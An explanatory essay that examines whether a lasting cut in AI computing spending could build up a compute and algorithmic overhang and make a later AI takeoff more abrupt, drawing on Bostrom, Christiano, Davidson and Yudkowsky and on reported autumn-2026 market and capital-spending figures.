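# Whether an AI investment bust could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability later

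## Takeoff speed, effective compute and overhang

An AI investment bust is a fall in actual spending on the computing behind artificial intelligence that lasts a year or more. A fall in share prices alone does not count. A bust would probably slow AI down, but it might also make later progress more abrupt. Chips could keep getting cheaper and researchers could keep finding better methods while investors stayed away. When investment returned, a developer could go straight to training a model much more capable than any before it. This possibility matters because people often take heavy spending on AI as a sign that AI will arrive gradually. Between 2010 and 2023, AI forecasters developed most of the terms needed to assess it.

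### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI that outperforms people at nearly all work. People who argue about its speed conflate how long the transition takes with how much of the world changes before it ends.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) classified takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff, as he defines it, begins when a machine matches the general ability of an ordinary adult and ends with a system vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

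In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the real disagreement about takeoff speed concerns what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. As he understood them, believers in fast takeoff expect weaker systems to be much less useful than he did, so that powerful AI arrives in a world that still looks roughly like 2018.

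He also gave a test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, almost any path would pass, because four years that contain a one-year doubling will usually show a doubling themselves. Suppose output starts at 100. Takeoff was slow if output grows to 200 over four years and then reaches 400 in the fifth. It was fast if output grows only to 109 over three years and then doubles to 218 in the fourth.

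"Slow" is a misleading word for the first of those paths. If the world economy doubles in four years, it grows about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. On this view, AI also disrupts ordinary life sooner than it does on the fast view. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

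Christiano argued for slow takeoff on the grounds that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of general AI would have almost as big an impact. He thought this pattern had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best objection he knew of was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If the last step before general AI resembles a chimpanzee, it will not be worth much, and general AI will come as a shock. He considered the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will select their weaker systems for usefulness. Others worried that scaling up a model might produce a jump. He replied that someone will have trained a worse model first, but this assumes that someone is paying for the worse model.

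Some readers object to measuring takeoff speed by economic output. One comment on *Takeoff speeds* said that economic progress may not track technological progress, so the measure turns a dispute about what machines can do into one about economics. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that forecasters overrate world output as a measure. The objection is fair for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, which could appear in a laboratory long before they affect national accounts. But the economic measure is useful for studying a bust because it shows whether the economy went through a period of partial transformation before the strongest systems arrived.

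The test also applies to history if one uses longer intervals. Kokotajlo, in research for the forecasting project AI Impacts, looked for doublings of world output that came before any doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, looks like a case, though the records are sparse. The centuries after 1300 come close. Output doubled in 300 years, and output in 1300 was less than twice its level 1,200 years earlier, but the 1,200 years ending in 1200 do include a doubling. Abrupt change by this standard is rare but may have happened at least once.

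Here, "slow takeoff" means that weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive, no matter how few years that takes. In a fast takeoff, capability jumps with little economic transformation beforehand.

### Effective compute

Developers make a modern AI model by training it: a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, over and over, until the model does well on a huge body of examples. The result depends heavily on how much computation goes into this and on how good the method is. Effective compute puts both into one quantity:

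effective compute = spending on the training run × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given capability, so after a threefold gain, one unit of computation achieves what used to take three.

Suppose that over some period a developer doubles its spending, chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods triple algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. The chips perform only three times as much arithmetic, and the remaining factor of three comes from the better methods. If the developer had kept its spending flat, effective compute would still have risen 4.5-fold.

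Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because gains that multiply can then be added. The ninefold gain is about 0.95 of an order of magnitude, with 0.30 from spending, 0.18 from chips and 0.48 from methods.

The formula treats money and ideas as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. A method that triples efficiency in a small experiment may do less, or more, in a frontier training run (one at or near the largest scale anyone is attempting). Spending can also fall sharply, unlike the other two factors, because chip designs and published methods remain available after investors leave.

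### Davidson's framework and the 10,000-fold gap

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) builds a forecast on this quantity. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and drew on an earlier forecast, the Bio Anchors report. His central assumption is that AI capability rises continuously as developers add training compute and improve their algorithms.

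Takeoff can then be measured as the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks people do, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. The larger this gap, the longer the world spends with AI that is useful but can't yet do all of these tasks.

The time needed to cross a gap in effective compute depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew ninefold every year, as in the invented example above, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about 4.2 years. If spending stayed flat and growth were 4.5-fold a year, the same gap would take about 6.1 years. A 100-fold gap would take about 2.1 years at the ninefold rate.

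Davidson himself expected something quicker. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Covering 10,000-fold in three years takes average growth of about 21.5-fold a year. His model gets there by letting growth accelerate: it includes increased spending on computing and hardware research, and also the help that partly capable AI gives to further progress. So money does a good deal of the work in this takeoff, and a version of it without the money would look different. (By Bostrom's clock, incidentally, a year from human level to well beyond it would be moderate. Others had called the kind of takeoff Davidson modelled slow.)

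The 10,000 is an unmeasured judgement from 2023, and it is unclear whether Davidson would still give the same number. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, contrasts its approach with his 2023 model, which covered partial automation and all the inputs to AI progress. The newer paper concentrates on how software progress accelerates once AI can do AI research by itself. Its results do not replace the older gap because they cover a different stage of AI progress. Readers who distrust the figure can try another in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets them enter their own parameters into the model that Epoch AI, a research organisation, coded for Davidson's report.

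In a framework like this, capability can jump suddenly only if effective compute does, which requires some of the ingredients of effective compute to already exist unused.

### Overhang

Forecasters call such a reserve an overhang. The idea goes back at least to a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). It discusses an argument by prominent AI researchers that computers with the processing power of a brain will become cheap within several decades, that these will probably lead to the software within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

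In his blog post *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) wrote that he and Carl Shulman had found that hardware helps AI, but that the link is weak in many fields. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. This suggested to them that progress might be limited by insight, which arrives slowly and in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

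If hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power to spare for extra copies, and further progress can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving past the level that human-level AI requires, so whoever finds the missing idea can run many copies at once, or fast ones, or big ones. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity (here, AI-driven progress that feeds on itself) that is both late and smooth.

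The overhang grows as the delay lengthens. A speaker quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog post, illustrated this with Moore's law. In the version Bostrom cites, computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, a dollar buys about 100 times as much computing power after a ten-year delay.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Bostrom then distinguished a hardware overhang, which he thought likely, from a content overhang, meaning existing text, such as the internet, that a new system could absorb. He considered an algorithm overhang of ready-made improvements possible but perhaps less likely. He added that the size of a hardware overhang depends on how much hardware the project already uses. A million dollars could enlarge a system that runs on a PC by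 a factor of thousands, but a system that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to scale.

These writers were thinking mainly about running a finished AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) also uses the term this way, for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives, so that as soon as there is one such system there are probably a great many. For a bust, the question is about training, and how much larger the next model could be than the last. A compute overhang in this sense is computing power that nobody is using for training but that someone could quickly buy or redirect to it. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better methods that researchers have found but nobody has yet applied at the largest affordable scale.

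Even when discussing only training, people use "overhang" for things that behave quite differently. The LessWrong page also lists a post titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*. On that site, to "taboo" a word is to drop it and say what one means instead. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory owns 100,000 AI chips, trains its models on 40,000 of them and uses the rest to serve customers.

The laboratory's other 60,000 chips, which are not used for training, are the closest thing to a literal stockpile. They serve customers, but the laboratory can move them to training at short notice. It would then have 2.5 times as much computation for training but would have to turn customers away.

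Suppose the laboratory could also afford 100,000 more chips but has not ordered them. With those it could train on 200,000 chips, five times as many as it uses now. But those chips may not exist yet, so the laboratory can turn its purchasing power into computation only as fast as suppliers can deliver. It can rent chips quickly while a cloud provider has capacity. Beyond that, factories have to make more chips, and someone has to house and power them. Bostrom estimated that building new factories normally takes several years.

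Unlike chips, unused algorithmic improvements don't have to be manufactured. If researchers have tripled algorithmic efficiency since the laboratory's last big run, the next run can use the whole gain from the first day, provided the improvements hold up at that scale. Combined with the fivefold gain from chips, the laboratory could then train with 5 × 3 = 15 times its present effective compute. The increase would be more gradual if most of it depended on chips the laboratory had yet to buy.

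An old objection to these arguments appears in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, where one participant asked why such resources would still be unused. If hardware is cheap and helpful, the people building slightly weaker systems will already have bought it, and a machine that can learn from the internet will have read it as its abilities grew. Another participant suggested that the ability to use these resources might itself arrive suddenly, but conceded that the sudden arrival would then need explaining.

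The objection is a good one, because anyone who predicts an overhang has to explain why people didn't use it up. Shulman and Sandberg's explanation was the missing insight. After a bust, the explanation would be a lack of money, and when funding returned, the overhang might let AI catch up with its old trend instead of merely resuming from where it stopped. However, a laboratory that cannot raise funds cannot buy the chips that everyone could afford in a boom, so much of the overhang would exist only for a buyer who still had cash or who got it back before the others did.

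## The inference from the boom, and how a bust would weaken it

People make two arguments from the money going into AI, and they often confuse them. The first is the track-record argument. Christiano and others who expected a slow takeoff said that investors would put a great deal of money into AI before it reached human level. Investors have done so, which is a reason to trust those forecasters a little more on takeoff too. The second, the no-overhang argument, uses the old objection to overhangs, that companies that already buy every chip they can use and try every promising method leave no large, easy improvement for somebody to make suddenly.

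A bust would do little to weaken the track-record argument, since a fall in spending next year can't change the fact that spending rose first. It would weaken the no-overhang argument more, because that argument holds only while investment continues.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the no-overhang argument with a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its products keep improving, but it sells almost none of them until the chief executive notices and hires salespeople. Sales then jump to millions of units overnight. To an outsider this looks like a sudden leap in ability, but it can happen only if the chief executive has ignored an obvious source of profit for years. AI companies want profit, so they should take each big improvement as soon as it becomes available. In a bust, however, the company knows it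 needs a sales department but can't pay for one.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies the no-overhang argument to strategy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) In the post, two people try to reconstruct OpenAI's thinking, which they did not fully accept. They thought it plausible that compute overhang is lower now than it will be later, which would favour building AGI soon, while takeoff is likely to be slower and more continuous. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, giving the smaller overhang as one reason to prefer short timelines. But they also list events that could make the supply of computing jump later, including a sudden increase in the capital available to buy it, which the end of a bust could bring.

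### What Christiano and Yudkowsky said about investment

In September 2021, Christiano debated takeoff in a series of online chats with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks a fast takeoff is much more likely than Christiano does. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano made two separate predictions. He expected that things nobody had spent much on would be easier to improve, and that people would spend so heavily on all the relevant AI technology that the supply of skilled workers would become the main limit. If a bust proved the second prediction wrong but the first still held, that would suggest a jump.

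Go was their main example of a neglected field. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a chat held a week later with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind had moved ahead of the old trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, a scale of playing strength. By DeepMind's figures, its AlphaZero program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and a generous measuring method, he settled on about ten years. His explanation for the jump was that almost nobody had been investing in better Go programs before DeepMind.

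Christiano did not expect AGI to arrive like this, because by then anyone hoping to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field jumped from $100 billion of research and development in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. In the later chat, he said that a big, accelerating rise in human investment near the end would make takeoff faster still.

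A bust followed by a recovery meets these conditions only in part. Lack of money is a reason unrelated to what AI can do. But researchers in a bust could keep using the models they already had, at least for work that needs little computing. More importantly, a bust does not erase past research. Christiano's $100 billion "ever" describes a field with little earlier work, such as Go before DeepMind. After a boom, researchers have already found and used many of the easy improvements. A jump after a bust would therefore have to come mostly from what chipmakers and researchers achieved during the bust, along with whatever the boom left unfinished.

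The investment forecasts also gave the two men something close to a test of their views. In the first chat, Yudkowsky said that trillions of dollars of AI investment and revenue sounded close to ruled out by his model. A week later he said, less categorically, that he would start to be surprised if AGI had more invested in it than a factory owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He said spending of more than $50 billion on particular AGI projects would start to be weak evidence for Christiano's view. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Christiano also estimated about $10 trillion for the whole effort, including chip manufacturing and data centres, though he gave this figure after seeing Yudkowsky's. He thought fast takeoff became significantly more likely as that total fell.

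Suppose an observer starts with even odds between the two views and accepts the factor of 20. After $10 trillion of spending, the observer should give Christiano's view a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. With a factor of two, the probability would be only 67%. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) described "vast levels of investment" that had made AI central to the US economy. But nobody has spent anything near $10 trillion, and Yudkowsky never ruled out large sums, so the factor for the track-record argument should currently be closer to two.

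A bust could reduce that credit, depending on its cause. Christiano counted low overall growth in AI as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he expected AI to reach absurd size quite fast. His record would look worse if investors left because customers had found AI not worth paying for, but much the same if they left because interest rates rose or a large lender failed.

### Yudkowsky's objections to the framing

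Yudkowsky argued that all the preliminary events Christiano was watching for could happen, including a trillion dollars going into what looks like AI research, and the system that mattered could still be a strange prototype developed outside the mainstream. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's first famous Go program, appeared, other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips behind it was trying to build anything similar. He similarly contrasted the Wright brothers' aircraft with the world's total spending on machines for travel. He thought someone might spend $1 billion on computing for the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, however much the industry was spending in total.

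Yudkowsky also doubted that investors are sensible enough to smooth anything out. On the day the second chat began, financial markets were dropping over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese company he had been reading about for weeks. He saw no reason to expect wise investing to make AI's economic impact early and smooth if traders in a huge, open market can't adjust prices smoothly to news that is already public. Christiano replied the next day that the market had fallen only 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande.

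The objection about prototypes doesn't depend on a bust, because it holds that cheap gains can remain during a boom in areas that investors don't fund. The bust argument concerns periods when companies can't get funding at all, and it is compatible with much more of Christiano's picture. It requires only that companies run out of money, even if they are competent, the path to AGI is obvious to everyone, and there is no secret prototype. It should therefore interest people who find Yudkowsky's prototypes far-fetched. Yudkowsky used his Evergrande example to make a more general point, but it supports the bust argument better than the Wright brothers example does.

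### The six premises

Neither man assembled these pieces into an argument about a bust. Joined to the older idea of an overhang, they give the following:

1. A bust halts or sharply cuts spending on AI computing before anyone builds transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did).
2. Chips keep improving in price-performance during the bust.
3. Researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms.
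4. Developers do not use these gains as they arrive.
5. Money returns quickly.
6. The resulting jump spans the dangerous range, meaning the whole of takeoff.

Many prominent people have warned of something like the start of this sequence, but their warnings are mostly about share prices, while the premise is about spending. Chatham House collected several of them: Altman thought investors were overexcited, the head of Alphabet saw "elements of irrationality", the Bank of England warned of a sharp correction, and the IMF compared valuations with those before the dot-com crash. In an exchange on writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one participant pointed out that shares could crash without investment falling much.

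Another participant in that exchange argued that a burst bubble would slow progress in both computing and algorithms, partly because fewer people would join the field. A deeper bust therefore makes the argument's first premise more likely but the next two less likely. Because the premises aren't independent, nobody can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. The argument can still hold if chips and algorithms improve more slowly than they did in the boom, as long as they improve enough over the length of the bust to make a large difference when the money returns.

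Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but it requires much more than a plateau in spending. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold during the bust, as in the earlier example. A developer that keeps its training budget flat has every reason to use the improvements as they arrive, so those gains would reach the world gradually, and only the later increase in the budget could produce a jump. For the largest training run to stay the same size, developers would have to cut its budget by about 78%, or stop training frontier models for a while and keep using the ones they had.

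The speed of the recovery matters for a similar reason. If investors came back over ten years, developers would use the accumulated gains gradually, and each new model would have time to affect the economy before the next one arrived. Christiano's example of a jump to $1 trillion in one year suggests how fast a recovery he had in mind.

The last premise concerns how advanced AI is when the bust begins. If the bust comes early, a 15-fold jump, like the hypothetical laboratory's, would cover only about 29% of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap, counting in orders of magnitude. If it comes late, a modest jump might close the rest of the gap, but weaker systems may have transformed the economy by then, in which case the takeoff would already count as slow. The argument therefore works only if the bust comes at an intermediate time or the jump is very large.

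### Undercutting an inference without refuting its conclusion

Someone sees dry pavement in the morning and concludes that it did not rain overnight. A neighbour then mentions that an awning covers that stretch of pavement. The dry pavement is now poor evidence, but the neighbour has given no reason to think that it rained. Philosophers call this an undercutting objection, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. A report from a second neighbour who got soaked at midnight would refute the conclusion itself.

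The first four premises only weaken the argument from current spending to a slow takeoff. If a bust could let unused gains accumulate, heavy spending today is weaker evidence that none will be left when AI approaches human level. Someone who accepted only these premises should move back towards what they believed about takeoff before considering the spending. They should keep their other reasons for expecting a slow takeoff, such as Christiano's point that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one. Predicting a fast takeoff requires the remaining premises as well, and even then the prediction applies only to futures in which the bust happens.

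Even an unlikely bust can weaken the inference, in proportion to how likely the bust is and how much it would change, so a low probability is not enough reason to dismiss the argument. The argument is also not a prediction that a bust will happen and make takeoff fast.

### How far the probability should move

A short formula makes the proportion explicit. Let p be the chance that a bust comes before transformative AI. Let q1 be the chance of an abrupt takeoff if no bust comes first, and q2 the chance if one does. Then

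P(abrupt) = (1 − p)·q1 + p·q2

If the chance of a bust is p = 0.3, and the chance of an abrupt takeoff is q1 = 0.2 without a bust and q2 = 0.4 with one, then the overall chance of an abrupt takeoff is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Someone who had ignored busts and put the chance at 20% should raise it only to 26%, because a bust doubles the chance only in the 30% of futures where it occurs.

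Subtracting q1 from both sides shows that the shift is p·(q2 − q1), here 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Because q2 can't exceed 1, even a bust that made an abrupt takeoff certain would raise the total only to 0.44 with p and q1 as above. If p is small, the shift is small whatever happens after the bust. The shift could also be negative, because companies might spend a long bust putting existing AI to work throughout the economy, which would make q2 lower than q1.

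Doubling the chance is a generous assumption. Suppose an abrupt takeoff is certain if a bust comes and the other five premises all hold, and otherwise has a chance of 0.2. For q2 to reach 0.4, the probability that all five hold must be 0.25, or about 0.76 for each premise given the ones before it. If each has a probability of only 0.6, all five hold with a probability of about 0.08. Then q2 is about 0.26 and the overall probability is about 0.22, hardly more than 0.2.

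Some published odds are available for q1, though they measure slightly different things. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano, the leading defender of slow takeoff, still gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the chance of going from AI that can do 20% of AI research and development to AI that can do all of it at roughly 10% in less than a year, 30% in less than three years and 70% in less than ten. His odds are about calendar time, and a three-year takeoff could still transform the economy before it finished.

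Plugging such numbers into the formula as q1 could count a bust twice. A forecaster who says "one in three" may already have allowed for financial crashes along with everything else, which would make the figure the total probability rather than q1. If Christiano's third is a total, then with p = 0.3 and q2 higher than q1 by 0.2, the probability is about 27% without a bust and 47% with one.

The value of p also depends on how long transformative AI takes to arrive. If the chance of a bust is 10% in any year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one is about 27% over three years and 65% over ten. With the same gap of 0.2, the shift is about 5 percentage points for someone who expects transformative AI in three years and 13 for someone who expects it in ten. So the bust argument should move people with long timelines the most.

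## What counts as a bust, and how far it would cut AI computing

Commentators use "the AI bubble bursting" for at least four different events: share prices falling, credit becoming more expensive or unavailable, companies cutting capital expenditure, and developers using less computing for frontier training. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Here, "bust" means only a lasting cut in capital expenditure, which affects takeoff only if it reduces the computing used for frontier training.

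Each of these can happen without the others. A company that pays for its data centres out of profits can keep building while its share price halves. One that relies on loans may have to stop building even if its share price holds up. A company that stops buying chips still has the ones it bought earlier. A developer could even cut training during a boom if it could earn more by selling the computing to customers.

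A legal cap on training, or a pause that developers adopt for safety, differs from a bust. Under a cap, developers keep their money and chips and can use both for other work, so they can start a very large training run almost as soon as the cap ends. After a bust, they first have to raise money and then wait for chips. A cap also binds rich and poor developers alike, whereas a bust mostly stops those that depend on outside funding. The two may also occur together. Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026) interprets the US midterm elections of November 2026 as a vote for stricter regulation of data centres. If new rules delayed construction and investors then lost interest, it would be hard to tell which had cut the spending.

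### The market fall of autumn 2026

Share prices and credit weakened in the autumn of 2026, while spending rose. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October but had fallen more than 10% by 20 November, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq composite lost 2,518.54 points that week, or 10.0%, and closed at 22,617.73. Fakti.bg (2026) gives the week's loss as 5.3%, but that was the fall on the Friday alone. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, calls the week's fall the Nasdaq's steepest since 2020, while Philenews' *Wall Street* (2026) calls it the biggest since April 2025.

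Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, did much worse than the indexes. Its shares closed at $125.84, close to half their October peak of about $243 (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss*, 2026).

Worries about AI spending caused part of this. At the end of October, Alphabet's shares fell 13%, their largest one-day fall ever, according to *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* (Singh, 2026). The company had just reported disappointing search revenue and a second straight quarter of negative free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. But American interest rates were also rising, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November before the board reinstated him on the 23rd. Croucher notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had meanwhile more than doubled, to $115.8 billion. Nvidia's share price had halved even as its sales grew, so a fall in share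 prices doesn't necessarily mean that chip purchases have fallen.

Credit had tightened before shares peaked. *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* (Mills, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September. The head of JPMorgan confirmed that his bank was lending more cautiously. Investors demanded yields above 15% on the debt of CoreWeave, one of the "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The largest technology companies could still borrow. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter and Alphabet raised $29 billion, according to *Big Tech cut share buybacks by 83% due to AI spending* (UA.News, 2026). So lenders had become more selective but were still funding AI.

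In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler (a giant cloud-computing company) to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months (CNA, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, 2026). Only 30% had expected this in October (Globes, *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, 2026). The survey ran from 6 to 12 November, before the worst week, so the share might have been higher a fortnight later. But one company trimming its budget by a few billion dollars would be enough to prove the 52% right. The managers' answers also reflected what they wanted, since a record net 38% thought companies were investing too much.

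Then a Wall Street Journal story reported that one customer, OpenAI, had ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Hindustan Times, 2026). OpenAI calculates this figure from active subscriptions and a yearly projection of recent usage, so it measures the current pace of sales, which had barely changed in two months.

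Reports in late September had put the same measure near $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) attributes the $20 billion gap to the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, but it is a bearish blog post and weak evidence for that explanation. The lower figure is safer to use because OpenAI's chief financial officer said in a November interview that the company had finished September close to $50 billion.

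Investors took the miss as a bad sign for the whole industry, and South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% the next day. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* sensibly cautions that even a prolonged slowdown at OpenAI would not necessarily mean that chip demand was collapsing.

### Spending had not fallen by early December

Total spending was still rising in the latest reports. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to company filings totaled in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The four besides Oracle spent $207 billion and planned to spend another $232 billion in the last three months of the year, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через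 ШІ*.

For most of these companies, the latest quarter ended in September, days before share prices peaked, so their accounts don't cover their reaction to the decline. Later company statements give some evidence, though the ones cited here came before the worst week. *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Amazon repeated their 2026 spending plans at the end of October, on the same days their shares were falling. *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 12 November the neocloud Nebius raised its spending forecast for the year from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion and projected $40–45 billion for 2027.

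One large company, Microsoft, did lower its spending forecast for the year, from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed outside suppliers for delivering computing capacity late, and expected spending to speed up in the first half of 2027. A lower forecast may therefore not signal a bust, since it can result from a shortage of data centres as well as from weaker enthusiasm for AI.

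In a forecast published on 30 November, after the sell-off, the rating agency Moody's expects the five companies and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), in *Moody's*. It does not expect demand for AI computing to weaken next year, but warns that higher funding costs could eventually slow the spending. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* gives a higher figure, but it includes SpaceX, which plans to spend heavily on data centres.

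Forecasters expect spending to level off from 2028. ICICI Bank's researchers put the five companies' capital expenditure at $1.069 trillion in 2027 and between $1.17 trillion and $1.21 trillion in each of the next three years, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). JPMorgan expects total AI investment to level off in 2028, after reaching $1.4 trillion. This would disappoint shareholders who had counted on growth, and the press might well call it a bust, but steady budgets would leave little unused for a later jump.

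### Why computing falls later than spending

Capital expenditure pays for new chips, and the old ones keep working. Suppose a company doubles its chip purchases every year, roughly as the five giants did with their spending, and each chip lasts four years. Over four years it buys 1,000 chips, then 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, so it owns 15,000. If a bust then makes it halve its purchases to 4,000 a year, after twelve months it has scrapped its 1,000 oldest chips and added 4,000. It now owns 18,000 chips and has a fifth more computing than before the bust.

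The table covers the same company over a longer period and adds two cases in which it cuts its purchases by 80%. Each entry is the number of working chips as a share of the number before the cut.

| Years after the cut | Purchases halved, chips last four years | Purchases cut by 80%, chips last four years | Purchases cut by 80%, chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120% | 104% | 97% |
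| 2 | 133% | 101% | 80% |
| 3 | 133% | 85% | 34% |
| 4 | 107% | 43% | 34% |

The company that halves its purchases has at least as many chips as before the cut throughout the next four years, but it falls far behind its earlier growth path (another year of doubling would have given it 30,000 chips). If chips last four years, an 80% cut has little effect on the fleet for the first two. Then the fleet shrinks sharply, because the huge purchases from the end of the boom wear out together. The numbers are invented and leave out improvements in the chips themselves, which would raise every entry after the cut.

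A bust of only a year or two might not reduce the total amount of AI computing. If it didn't, researchers could keep applying new methods, which would leave fewer unused ones to cause a sudden jump in capability later.

Todd made a similar point to a reader who feared that a burst bubble would slow AI badly. He replied that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of growth in computing, so cuts made now might not have an effect for a couple of years. By then, further advances might have attracted new investment. The reader changed his mind and now thinks lower investment and weaker AI are less likely to reinforce each other.

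### Orders, leases and chips that nobody would switch off

Companies have also promised to keep spending. In mid-2026 the five giants had about $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its measure of their debt. About $1 trillion of that was for data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Chipmakers have already sold almost all the AI memory they will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz.

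Microsoft's cutbacks in 2024 and 2025 show that some data center commitments are firmer than others. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, which draws on research by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that Microsoft stopped signing new leases in mid-2024. It dropped about two gigawatts of planned capacity covered only by non-binding letters of intent and froze another 1.5 gigawatts that it had planned to build itself, but it kept its binding agreements. The cutbacks hurt suppliers less than people had feared, because much of the leased space was already under construction and Oracle and CoreWeave took over business that Microsoft no longer wanted. In a general bust, fewer companies would be eager to step in.

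The value of a contract also depends on whether the customer can pay. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢* (2026) reports that a July note from Moody's described a circular arrangement in which cloud companies invest in AI laboratories that then spend the money on the same companies' computing. If one of the big laboratories failed, a good part of the order book could be worth much less than it appears.

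But the data centres would still be there, and it would be foolish to switch them off. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts four years and draws one kilowatt, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $700 a year, while its purchase price works out at $7,500 a year. If rents collapsed to $2,000 a year, the chip would be a terrible investment, but the owner would already have spent the $30,000 and should keep the chip running as long as the rent also covers upkeep.

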